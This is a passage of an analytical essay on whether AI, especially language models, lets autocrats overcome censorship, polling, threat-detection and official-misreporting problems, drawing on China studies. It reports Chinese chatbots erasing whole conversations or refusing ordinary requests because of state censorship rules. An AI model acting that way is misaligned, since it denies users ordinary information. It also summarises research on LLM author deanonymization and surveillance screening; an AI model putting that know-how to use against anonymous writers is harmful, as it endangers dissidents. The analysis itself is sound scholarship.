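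Foreign data has limits. Law (2026), a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, points out in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* that people inside China write about politics in homophones, puns and euphemisms that people on Western platforms don't need. He cites simulations in which imported posts did not make up for the bias in the domestic data. This is compatible with Yang's result, since the Twitter posts could help a lot without removing all of the bias. Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors can't learn coded language from their posts.

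### LLMs and coded speech

Yang's experiment began with a classifier that relied almost entirely on its training examples. An LLM already has something close to Yang's remedy, because its developers trained it on vast amounts of text from many countries. A censor can also tell an LLM in ordinary words what to look for, instead of collecting thousands of example posts.

At least one Chinese organisation seems to have worked this way. TechCrunch examined a leaked dataset of 133,000 pieces of content for an LLM to check, with instructions to flag any political satire, including historical analogies that make a point about current leaders. A list of banned words can't detect that a post about a vain emperor is really about Xi, because that takes knowledge of history and politics, which LLMs have plenty of. The dataset shows what its makers wanted from the model, but not how often the model got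 it right.

Law argues that AI "cannot censor ideas it has never read". The usual example is the "White Paper" protests of November 2022, when people across China held up blank sheets of paper against the government's COVID-19 restrictions. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* says they signalled dissent without writing anything forbidden. A classifier trained on forbidden words would have found nothing to flag. But those protests came before LLMs were in wide use. A current model, given posts of blank paper from hundreds of accounts on the same evening and the replies to them, would probably work out what the paper meant.

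Even crude systems can react quickly once officials know what to look for. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi and Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Law describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about "immortality". The message vanished from the user's phone, and the colleague never received it. When another user tried the same phrase, the app censored it automatically. Blocking a word for everyone also blocks messages about religion or fantasy novels, but an LLM could let most of those through.

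Chinese models are themselves censored, which could make them less useful for learning what citizens are afraid to say. The political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex, in an interview in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that she had asked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about visiting a section of the Great Wall. When its answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the chatbot erased the whole conversation, including the ticket prices. Roberts told Truex that DeepSeek had refused to analyse some Chinese legal documents and had got others wrong. Roberts suggested that censorship could undermine the work of police who used such a model to look for dissent.

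This is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. According to Pan, the software around the model deletes whole chats, and a security agency could run the model on its own computers without that software. A system that refuses to discuss Mao must also recognise mentions of him, which is most of what a censor needs. Gaps in the training text would be harder to fix, because a model that had never read about an event could miss a joke about it. But a regime can train its own censorship model on uncensored text that it keeps from the public.

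Yang wrote in 2024 that better algorithms, more computing power and more data could not solve the authoritarian data problem. That may be right if all the data come from inside the country. But LLMs seem to weaken the problem considerably for recognising forbidden speech, and Yang's result with Twitter posts suggests why. LLMs have not removed the need for people. In March 2026, Law still described a system in which AI does the first scan and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases.

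### Measuring what people think

Unlike a censor, who only has to judge existing posts, a pollster also has to account for people who post nothing. An LLM that understood every post on Weibo perfectly would still be reading only what people had dared to publish. It could summarise complaints about hospitals or unpaid wages very well, because people post them, but it would have much less to go on if asked what people thought of the ruler.

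State propaganda in training data adds another bias. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public dataset for training LLMs, for text that overlapped with articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state. It found more than 3.1 million matching documents. That was 1.64 percent of the total, but 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 percent.

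To see how such text affects a model, they further trained Llama 2 13B, a small model from Meta, on different kinds of Chinese documents. After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect. The original model said yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, while the version trained on scripted news denied it and cited the "people's democracy".

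The same pattern appears in commercial models and outside China. Waight and colleagues studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of a language's speakers. In countries with less media freedom, models gave more favourable accounts of the regime when asked in the local language. Good Authority reports a similar result across 38 countries for GPT-5.5, a more recent OpenAI model. The experiment with Llama matters because comparisons between countries can't prove that state media caused the difference.

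These studies measured how models describe a government, not how well they estimate what its citizens think. Still, they suggest that if a ruler asked an LLM about the public mood, the answer might partly reflect his own propaganda. Removing the propaganda first would be difficult, since only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites and the rest had spread across the internet. His analysts could ask in English, which gave less favourable answers about China, but English-language text reflects the views of foreigners more than those of people in Henan.

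Researchers also use LLMs to simulate survey respondents. They describe a person to the model, for instance a 45-year-old factory worker in Henan, and ask it to answer as that person would. This could make polling cheaper in a democracy, but an autocrat would struggle to check whether the answers were correct. Suppose 94 percent of real workers tell a pollster that they support the leader, but only 65 percent mean it. A simulation that produced 94 percent would match the survey but give the ruler no new information, while one that produced 65 percent would look wrong because it didn't match. The ruler could ask the model what the worker would tell a trusted friend, but to check the answer he would need recordings of many such conversations, which he would have only if he had been spying on people in private.

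Many autocrats can eavesdrop on citizens, or at least track their behaviour. Phones record where people go, and payment apps record what they buy. Such behaviour is harder to fake than applause. Someone who praises the leader in public but buys software to get round internet censorship, moves savings abroad and skips every voluntary rally is probably not a keen supporter. An LLM could combine hints like these with the wording of private messages. But the government would still have to find out what the hints mean. The software's buyer might be a dissident, or a student who wants to watch foreign television. To learn how often each is the case, the government needs to know the true opinions of at least some people, which is the information it lacks.

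List experiments offer a partial solution, because a group's average opinion can be checked even if each person's can't. A government could have its AI estimate support in twenty provinces from phone records, run a list experiment in each, and see whether the rankings agree. If list experiments understate support by about the same amount everywhere, the error would cancel out when provinces are compared. The government might then learn that support was falling faster in one province than in another without knowing the true level in either. That could be enough to decide where to send money or police, but it would be far from enough to judge whether a particular person is dangerous.

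### What people tell chatbots

Chatbots could give rulers a more candid source of information about citizens. People ask them about debts, illnesses and disputes with employers, often in more detail than they would give a neighbour. In China these conversations are also concentrated in a few services. The government blocks ChatGPT, and Roberts expects most people there to use DeepSeek instead. A state that could read the logs would see what worried people before they signed a petition.

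A chatbot also keeps people's complaints hidden from one another, as a secret poll does. A thousand people who complain about a governor on social media can see each other's complaints, but if they complain to a chatbot, only the company, and perhaps the state, can tell how many they are. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) argues that autocrats mainly want to restrict information that helps people coordinate. If so, a ruler should be glad to let people complain privately to a chatbot.

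Pan says that the Chinese government has so far required every model on the domestic market to censor its output, and that the models now refuse questions about censored people and events. A citizen whose conversation disappears at the word "Mao" learns not to type it again. The rule probably makes sense to officials who worry about what a chatbot might tell people, but it also deprives them of some information that citizens might otherwise have revealed in their conversations.

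Punishing users would do more damage. If the police arrested someone for a remark to a chatbot and the news got out, other users would become more careful, and the logs would start to look as guarded as posts on Weibo. A ruler who wanted users to stay candid would have to stop the police from using the logs, even when they contained something the police wanted to know. He could keep the practice secret, but every arrest would risk exposing it. Roberts expects people to adapt to AI surveillance as they have adapted to censorship, by working out what the government collects and doing something else.

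People would not hide everything, though. Someone with a sick child would still ask a chatbot about the hospital that turned the child away. Chatbot logs would probably remain a good source on everyday grievances long after they stopped reliably showing how popular the ruler is. Petitions already provide roughly the same information, but from far fewer people and much later.

### Predicting what people would do in a crisis

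The threshold models of Granovetter and Kuran imply that even a perfect measure of private opinion would not be enough for a ruler to predict when people will revolt. Suppose 15,000 people in a city would join a protest once they saw 5,000 in the street, and another 200,000 would join once they saw 20,000. If 4,900 people turn up on the first evening, they go home, but if 5,100 turn up, the crowd grows to 20,100 and then to 220,100. An AI system with data on every resident's threshold would still have to predict the first evening's turnout to within about 2 percent, and turnout could depend on whether it rains.

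Macy and Evtushenko's simulations with occasional mistakes suggest that real crowds are less finely balanced than this. But thresholds are harder to know than the example assumes, since most people have never had to decide whether to join a revolt. Their opinions may also change along with the crowd. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2022) uses survey experiments to study whether autocrats are popular partly because people believe they are popular. If so, some sincere supporters would stop supporting the ruler once they saw that others had, and even a machine that could read minds would have counted them as loyal a week earlier.

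A model that predicts revolts also has few past cases to learn from. A censorship model can train on millions of posts, but a country may go decades between serious revolts, and the last one may have been organized with leaflets at factory gates rather than online.

AI could still help a ruler without making an exact forecast. The 2022 movement against China's COVID-19 restrictions grew over months despite extensive censorship and surveillance, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. An LLM reading complaints from every province could have shown that anger at the lockdowns was rising, and perhaps which rules people hated most. That might have persuaded the leadership to relax the rules earlier, if officials had been willing to hear it and pass it on. The government abandoned the policy soon after the protests.

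Once a crisis begins, people say in public what they had been hiding, so opinion becomes much easier to measure. An LLM could then summarise a country's mood in minutes, where human analysts might need days. But once people speak openly, protesters can also see that others share their views.

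## Can AI pick out the few people who threaten a regime?

A ruler who can't predict when a crowd will form might still prevent it by arresting the people who would organise it, but he has to identify them first. The political scientists Jason Anastasopoulos and Jason Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI will never do this reliably across a whole population, however much it improves. In their view, any threshold for flagging people involves a trade-off between missing real threats and flagging harmless people, and real threats are so rare that searching for them produces many false alarms. They add that people change their behaviour once the state starts measuring it, and that officials distort the data.

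### The calibration dilemma

A system that searches for threats typically gives each person a risk score, and someone has to set the score at which the police act. Lowering this threshold means the system misses fewer real threats (false negatives) but wrongly flags more harmless people (false positives).

Suppose organisers mostly score between 60 and 90 and ordinary people mostly score below 50, but a few ordinary people with unusual habits score 80. A threshold of 85 spares almost all harmless people but misses most of the organisers. Lowering it to 60 catches most of them but also flags the ordinary people with unusual habits. Better software can separate the two groups' scores further, but as long as the scores overlap, no threshold avoids both errors. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

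False alarms and missed opponents can both hurt a ruler. False alarms lead to wrongful detentions, which anger families, and analysts overlook real warnings among thousands of useless ones. Missed opponents keep organising while the ruler thinks he is safe. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect regimes to tighten their thresholds, provoke a backlash and then abruptly loosen them. They interpret China's retreat from its COVID-19 controls in 2022 as an example of this pattern.

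### Ten threats among a million people

The base rate is the share of a population that has the trait a system is meant to detect. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's example it is very low, with ten real threats among a million people, and a system that is 99 percent accurate scans everyone. If that means it correctly classifies 99 percent of threats and 99 percent of harmless people, it will flag 9.9 of the ten threats on average. It will also flag 1 percent of the 999,990 harmless people, or about 10,000, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

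(Accuracy is a poor yardstick for this task anyway. A program that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.999 percent of the population.)

They conclude that "no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events". That is true of a single check with a fixed error rate, but a regime with more processing power can check again. Suppose a second check is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first check's. It only has to cover the 10,010 or so people the first one flagged, and it clears all but about 100 of the harmless ones while still flagging 9.8 of the threats. A third check, on those 110 or so people, leaves 9.7 threats and one harmless person, so about nine flags in ten are correct.

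Working with odds gives the same result. Before any check, the odds that a given person is a threat are 1 to 99,999. Each check is 99 times as likely to flag a threat as a harmless person, so being flagged by all three multiplies the odds by 99 × 99 × 99, or about 970,000, which brings them to about 9.7 to 1.

The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on whether follow-up is expensive and whether the checks make the same mistakes.

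Follow-up has taken a lot of labor because people had to do it. If an officer needs one day per person, the second check takes 10,000 working days, or roughly 45 officers for a year. Without enough staff, the checks can become superficial, as they did in Xinjiang, in north-west China. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers data on residents and flags people for officials to investigate. One official told Human Rights Watch (2020) that they could never have finished the checks if they had taken them all seriously. When the system lost track of a villager, they would visit and ask whether he had been working in the fields and hadn't gone anywhere. If he said yes, they recorded that everything was fine.

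LLM agents could make some of this work much cheaper. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had agents search the web for the person behind an online profile, and each search cost $1 to $4. Ten thousand follow-ups at that price would cost $10,000 to $40,000. Judging whether somebody is dangerous takes more than finding a name, but a national security service could afford it even at a hundred times the price.

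### When a second check repeats the first one's mistakes

An independent check is harder to get than a second reading of the same data. Human Rights Watch describes a Uyghur woman, "Ms. T", whom IJOP flagged for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. A second program reading the same phone records would have found the same four calls. Human Rights Watch got new information by calling the number, which Ms. T's sister answered.

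Suppose one in ten of the harmless people flagged by the first check have something like this in their records, and every later check misreads it too. The other errors are still independent.

| Checks passed | Real threats still flagged | Harmless people still flagged if all errors are independent | Harmless people still flagged if one error in ten always repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.9 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
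| 2 | 9.8 | 100 | 1,090 |
| 3 | 9.7 | 1 | 1,001 |

With this modest amount of repetition, only about one flag in a hundred is correct after three checks, and a fourth would barely help. A list of 1,000 people that contains nearly all of the real threats would still be valuable to a regime that could watch everyone on it closely, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whom to imprison.

LLMs tend to repeat one another's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time; random guessing would have produced 33 percent. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the same measure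 reached 87 percent on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of those questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. These studies tested models on exam questions rather than on judgments about suspects, but a police force that ran three LLMs over the same file should expect far less than three independent opinions.

In one test, a model asked the same question repeatedly made mostly the same errors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, five times to identify who wrote comments on the discussion site Reddit. It was wrong about 70 percent of the time in each run. If its errors had been independent, it would have missed about 16 percent of the writers in all five runs, but it missed 63 percent.

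But the wrong names often changed from run to run. The model gave the same name in all five runs for 32.6 percent of the comments, and the right name in all five for 25 percent of the comments. So when all five runs agreed, the name was right about three-quarters of the time, compared with less than a third for a single answer. Agreement between runs is less useful for deciding whether someone is a threat, because every wrong answer about a harmless person is the same one, that they are a threat.

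A second check can do better if it examines the evidence more carefully or finds new evidence. Lermen and colleagues tried to match LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. When 99 percent of guesses had to be correct, a quick comparison found 4.4 percent of the matches. Having an LLM then reason about the likeliest candidates raised the share to 45.1 percent. An agent investigating Ms. T could have found new evidence by looking up whose number it was, if it had access to the right records.

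Disguise causes the opposite problem. An organiser who leaves his phone at home and pays in cash looks ordinary in both his phone and bank records. If each check catches only 70 percent of organisers and the regime acts only on people flagged by all three, it will find about 3.4 of the ten, even if the errors are independent. If it instead acts on any single flag, it will again target tens of thousands of harmless people. More checks improve the trade-off between missing organisers and targeting harmless people, but they don't remove it.

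### People adapt, and nobody knows the error rate

Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in 1975, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. Suppose organisers favour a certain file-sharing app and the police start arresting its users. Organisers will hear about the arrests sooner than most people and delete the app, so the police will then mostly be arresting people who used it to share films. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a model trained on past behaviour will always lag behind such changes.

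The police can also treat evasion as suspicious. Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Xinjiang's Aksu prefecture, and the recorded reasons for detention included repeatedly switching off a phone and going "off grid". This makes hiding riskier, but it also catches people whose phones turn off because of bad batteries. An LLM that can work out new slang from context should shorten the lag that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, but it can't do much about a conversation between two people who left their phones at home.

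Officials can also distort the data by suppressing alerts when their superiors want stability or inflating them when their superiors want vigilance. The Xinjiang official told Human Rights Watch that arrest quotas had led police to pick people up at random, including drunks and people who argued with neighbours, and accuse them of extremism. A model trained on those arrests would wrongly link drunkenness to extremism.

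The 99 percent figure is hard to verify for any real system. With only ten true threats, each one the system misses lowers its detection rate by ten percentage points. Once the police have detained somebody, they can't find out what he would have done if left alone. So a regime could easily believe its system was 99 percent accurate when it was much worse.

### Finding a known person

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that recognising somebody whose photograph is already on file is much easier. In London, police cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the cameras scanned more than three million faces in a year, produced ten false alerts and led to 962 arrests. At that rate of false alerts, scanning a million people would produce about three, rather than 10,000.

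The watchlist held about 16,800 people in January 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). In six hours on one high street that month, the cameras scanned roughly 18,000 faces and produced 12 alerts, all correct. These are the force's own figures, and they don't show how many wanted people walked past unrecognised. But they do show that police can search for rare targets without getting many false alarms. The false alarms in the million-person example result from a low base rate combined with a 1 percent error rate. That error rate can be thousands of times lower when the target has a distinctive face and the police have a picture of it.

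A camera cannot record someone's intention to organise a strike next year. Better cameras therefore help an autocrat much more against dissidents he already knows about than against people who have not yet done anything. That could still be a large advantage, because opposition movements often have known leaders, and he can start looking for other dissidents among the people those leaders meet.

### Naming anonymous writers

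An anonymous critic is a partly known target, because the regime has seen what the critic wrote but doesn't know who wrote it. LLMs have become surprisingly good at working out who wrote an anonymous text.

Lermen and colleagues took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the details that identified them directly, and had an AI agent try to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess about the rest. People who publish their real names are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. A harder test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before release. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists, and nine of those names appeared to be right.

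They also tested the base-rate problem directly, using Reddit histories split into pairs of accounts. They estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the system would find about 9 percent of the matches, and nine in ten of its guesses would be correct. It could do this because it didn't have to guess when its confidence was low.

The test was too small to confirm this result. To be right that often, the system could wrongly name only about one in a million of the accounts that had no match, and the test included only about 5,000 such accounts. Even with no errors in 5,000 attempts, the true error rate could be as high as six in 10,000, and at that rate fewer than two guesses in 100 would be correct. The experiment shows that a cautious system can make very few mistakes, but not that it makes few enough to search a whole country.

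Desai and colleagues gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of possible authors. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) criticises earlier studies of this kind for failing to separate the test texts from the models' training data. Training data is unlikely to explain this result, because neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. On the texts from public sources, Fable 5.2 was right 87 percent of the time when it put its confidence at 25 percent or more.

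Success depended heavily on how much of a person's other writing the model had probably seen. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69 percent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same community over the past year, but only 2 percent of comments by people who had not posted there. It identified none of the conference reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar. A well-known blogger who starts an anonymous account is therefore in much more danger than a factory worker who has never published anything. Success also depended on the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the test that a government could download and run itself, identified who wrote 5 percent of the reviews.

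Writers can disguise themselves, with some success. When Desai and colleagues had one AI model rewrite Reddit comments to hide the author's style, another model's success rate fell from 16.8 to 10.4 percent. Ordinary use of AI may also blur styles. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that polishing texts with LLMs reduced the variation in their complexity by 21 to 50 percent. But rewriting keeps the content, and a complaint about a particular factory's night shift narrows the list of possible authors however it is worded.

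### Rulers who tolerate false positives

A ruler may not care that most of the people he detains are harmless. If one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat, detaining everyone flagged makes sense to him whenever missing that threat would harm him more than about a thousand times as much as detaining a harmless person. A ruler who thinks one good organiser could bring him down, and that the detainees' families are powerless, may well detain them all.

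Xinjiang's authorities seem to have accepted many false alarms. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, obtained a secret bulletin about one week in June 2017 in which IJOP, the region's predictive policing system, listed 24,412 "suspicious persons" in southern Xinjiang. According to The Irish Times' *China Cables*, officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, formally arrested 706 more and put another 2,096 under preventive surveillance. Human Rights Watch's analysis of a list of detainees from Aksu prefecture suggests that the great majority of people flagged there had done nothing illegal or violent.

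What happened to flagged people varied a lot by prefecture. According to the translation in Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), officials interned or arrested about 92 percent of the people flagged in Hotan, but only 32 percent in Kezhou. The more likely explanation is that local officials were in effect setting their own thresholds, whatever the software's designers had intended, though the two lists may have contained different kinds of people.

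Mass detention can weaken people's reason to obey, but only with more errors than the one-in-a-thousand figure suggests. In the million-person example, if the police detain everybody the first check flags, nearly all the detainees are harmless. But a harmless person has only a 1 percent chance of being detained, compared with 99 percent for an organiser, so staying out of politics still greatly reduces a person's risk.

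Obedience protects people much less when the police detain a large share of the harmless population. ICIJ cites a report that police in some villages of southern Xinjiang had orders to detain nearly 40 percent of adults. If obedient people face a 40 percent risk of detention and organisers face 99 percent, obedience still helps. Random arrests to fill a quota reduce the difference further, and people who expect to be detained anyway have less to lose by resisting.

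Samantha Hoffman, an analyst of Chinese surveillance, sees the apparent randomness as useful to the state. She told ICIJ that people are afraid partly because they can't tell when they have done something wrong. Uncertainty about the rules can make people avoid many harmless activities as well as the forbidden ones, but probably only while they believe that caution makes them safer.

### Deterrence through believed surveillance

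Surveillance can also prevent opposition without identifying anyone. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed a circular prison, the panopticon, in which one guard could look into any cell at any moment. Prisoners would behave because they could never be sure the guard wasn't looking. In the same way, people who believe the police follow up half of all critical remarks will behave as if that were true, even if the police can follow up only one in fifty. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff" and argue that governments and technology firms both encourage it by exaggerating what AI can do.

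They expect the bluff to stop working once people see the system fail, and point to women in Iran who kept defying the dress code in front of AI cameras. They also cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people were less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But someone who no longer trusts a program's forecasts might still be terrified that it will get him arrested. Visible false negatives, such as a protester who walks past the cameras and goes home, should weaken deterrence, while false positives may just add to the fear. When officials in Henan province turned bank depositors' COVID-19 health codes red to keep them from protesting, they showed that the system was corrupt, not that it failed to detect people.

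Anastasopoulos and Lian don't measure how much opposition the belief in surveillance prevents, so the size of the effect is uncertain. LLMs could make the effect last longer by making the belief more accurate. A government that can cheaply read every message has less need to bluff, and people who test the limits are more likely to get caught.

Successful deterrence would make the remaining organisers harder to find, though. If fear cut the number of organisers from ten to five in a population of a million, a single 99 percent accurate check would still flag about 10,000 harmless people, and only one flag in two thousand would be correct. The five who carried on would probably also be better than average at hiding.

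## Can AI give the centre a true picture of the country?

A ruler learns about most of his country from his own officials, who have as much reason to mislead him as citizens do. Officials hide events, such as a bad harvest or the theft of a road budget, and events tend to leave traces that somebody else can check, in a satellite image or a bank account. AI should therefore be better at exposing what dishonest officials hide than at uncovering what frightened citizens hide, which is mostly their opinions.

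### What officials leave out

In December 2014 somebody leaked the emails of a Communist Party propaganda department in a Chinese prefecture, the level of government between a province and its counties. Part of the department's job was to monitor local people's online complaints and report them to the province. According to *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018), it recorded 1,412 complaints between January and November 2014 and sent the province 590 of them.

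Complaints that accused the prefecture's own government of embezzlement, graft or violence were less likely to reach the province than complaints about schools or pollution. The department also tended to hold back accusations against counties where the prefecture's leaders had been born or had worked, and to pass on those against other counties. Pan and Chen considered some innocent explanations, including that officials took some complaints for hearsay (Stanford News, 2018). But hearsay can't easily explain why the leaders' connections mattered, because it should be about as common in one county as in the next.

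The department mostly left things out rather than lying. Omission is safer, because an inspector who checks the reports will find that the complaints in them are real. The department also had a strong motive, since the prefecture's party leaders decide whether to promote their head of propaganda. Pan and Chen sampled 54 prefectures across China and found that leaders in 45 of them had similar career incentives. The emails come from only one prefecture, though, and its officials may have told the province more by phone.

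Superiors also don't always want to know what their subordinates are doing. Pan and Chen suggest that a provincial leader who can't afford better monitoring may choose not to look, so that he can plead innocence if a scandal breaks.

LLMs could largely solve this problem for a province that wanted to know. Most of the complaints stayed online, on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor. The province could have read them itself, but the labour made that difficult. Pan and Chen cite an estimate that finding three years of strikes in the relevant Weibo posts would take 2,080 hours, or about a year's work for one person. An LLM could read the same posts far faster and list the complaints that the prefecture had left out. Local officials might then frighten people out of complaining, and the centre would face citizens' self-censorship instead.

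### Numbers that officials make up

Officials also falsify figures. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared countries' reported economic growth with satellite measurements of the growth in their night-time light. Places get brighter as they get richer, and governments can't easily fake the light. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, even after allowing for many other differences between countries. He estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent. A country that grew by 4 percent a year would report 5.4 percent, and after ten years its official economy would be 14 percent larger than its actual one.

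Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as international trade. They exaggerate public investment and government consumption, for which outsiders have no records of their own. So officials seem to lie less when someone else also records what they are reporting.

Governments may publish inflated figures to impress foreigners, so the 35 percent doesn't show that rulers are fooled. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, China's former premier Li Keqiang reportedly admitted that the country's GDP figures were unreliable. But even a ruler who knows the figures are inflated will find it hard to correct them if the amount of exaggeration varies. Martinez found more exaggeration where governments had stronger incentives to exaggerate. If the same is true of provinces, the governor who most wants a promotion will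 inflate his figures the most, and dividing every province's growth by 1.35 will still overstate his performance relative to an honest governor's.

Some rulers have taught their officials to lie by punishing unwelcome findings. The Becker Friedman Institute notes that the Soviet government executed the civil servants in charge of its 1937 census because it disliked their findings. The mathematician Vakhtang Putkaradze (2024) models the effect of such fear in a paper also called *The Dictator's Dilemma*. In his model, a ruler with a production plan corrects any shortfall he can see, but his advisers hide part of the shortfall.

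Suppose the grain harvest is 10 million tonnes below plan and the advisers hide 6 million. The ruler sees a shortfall of 4 million, so he sends more tractors and workers. He stops when the reported shortfall reaches zero. By then the real shortfall is 6 million tonnes, the amount his advisers are hiding.

In most of the model, advisers can hide more over time but never less. If an adviser suddenly told the truth, the reported shortfall would jump, and he would have to explain why without admitting his earlier lies. Bad weather and other shocks keep opening new gaps, and advisers hide part of each one. The ruler governs effectively for a few months to a year. Output then drifts further and further from the plan while he still thinks he is doing reasonably well.

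Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940. This is weak support, because forced collectivisation would have damaged harvests in those years even if Stalin's advisers had been honest. The model's assumption that lies can't shrink is more useful. It holds only while all the information comes from the people who told the earlier lies, so it would no longer hold if a machine measured the harvest directly.

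### When machines replaced the reports

China has tried this with air pollution. City leaders' careers have depended partly on environmental targets since 2005, and for years cities reported their own pollution readings. In 2013 the central government declared a "war on pollution" and had automatic monitoring stations built, eventually about 1,500 in 367 cities.

Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared air pollution readings from just before and just after each city's monitoring became automatic, a method economists call regression discontinuity design. Installing a new meter doesn't make the air dirtier, so a sudden jump in the readings most likely comes from the reporting. Across 654 comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (particles small enough to breathe in) rose by 35 percent immediately and stayed higher. If the new readings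 were accurate, the old ones had understated pollution by about a quarter.

Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, so city residents had apparently believed the old figures. The central government had been missing the same information. Automation immediately gave it a much better picture, using sensors with a data connection and no AI.

Local officials then adapted to the sensors. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin et al., 2024) used satellite data to show that cities concentrated their efforts around the monitors, where pollution fell by 3.2 percent compared with areas farther away. That reduction was real, but officials elsewhere distorted the readings by spraying water near the sensors. In Xi'an, they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers, sometimes removing it when the readings fell suspiciously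 low.

In 2016 the central government took the monitoring stations away from local environment bureaus and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms directly and assigned each one cities in several provinces, to make them less likely to form ties with local officials. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities began giving these firms other work. The chance that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

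After a city signed such a contract, the pollution readings from its stations fell, but satellite measurements of the city did not. Officials also took less action against polluting firms within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that collusion undid between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's gains in the cities that signed.

Lin Yang (2026), in *Discussion of Strategic Capture of Monitors*, doubts that the evidence proves collusion. The satellite data average pollution over areas about 10 kilometres wide. If a city moved its dirty factories from 2 to 7 kilometres away from a station, the station's readings would fall without any tampering, while the satellite data would show no change. A city also has ordinary reasons to hire a firm that already runs monitors there. Lin Yang adds that even if Fisman and colleagues are right, the reform made cheating more expensive,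 because a city that once tampered with its readings for free now had to give a firm a contract in return for its help.

Some cheating continued. In 2018 the authorities detained 16 people in the city of Linfen, including environment officials and staff of the firm that ran the stations. They had blocked air inlets, sprayed the sensors and pointed electric fans at them, which cut the readings by 30 to 50 percent.

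AI could help catch this. Fisman and colleagues found their pattern by matching procurement contracts with station readings and satellite data, and a central government could have AI agents run the same comparison on every city every week. Outsiders are losing the ability to do this because the public procurement database has shown only the last three years of contracts since 2024. The government's agents would still face Lin Yang's problem of telling a bribe from a sensible contract. Someone would have to visit the station to find out, and that person could also be bribed.

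### Zero Trust

The Chinese Academy of Sciences worked with the Communist Party's internal discipline bodies to build Zero Trust, an AI system for detecting corrupt officials. Stephen Chen described it in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (*South China Morning Post*, February 2019). The system could search more than 150 central and local government databases, and it mapped officials along with their relatives and friends. If an official's cousin bought a new car or bid for a government contract, it estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities if that chance passed a set level. It could also use satellite images to check whether a village had got the road the government had paid for.

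Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. The system ran in only 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country, most of them poor and remote. One researcher on the project said they had chosen such places to avoid large-scale resistance among officials.

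They met resistance anyway. A party disciplinary official in Jiangxi province said that no officials had wanted to hand over their data, but that they usually did under "a bit of pressure". Some questioned whether any law allowed a computer to search sensitive databases. By the time of Chen's article, at least three local governments in Hunan province had switched the system off, and the researchers saw little or no hope of extending it nationwide. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, concludes that Zero Trust probably worked too well for the local governments subject to it.

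That may be true, but much of the evidence comes from people who worked on the system, and people whose product is cancelled often believe it was cancelled for working too well. Chen doesn't report how many innocent officials the system flagged. One researcher conceded that it was bad at explaining how it reached its conclusions, which would bother honest officials as well as corrupt ones. Whatever their motives, the officials under surveillance were able to turn the system off. Beijing could have ordered them to keep it running, but improving the algorithm would not have stopped them.

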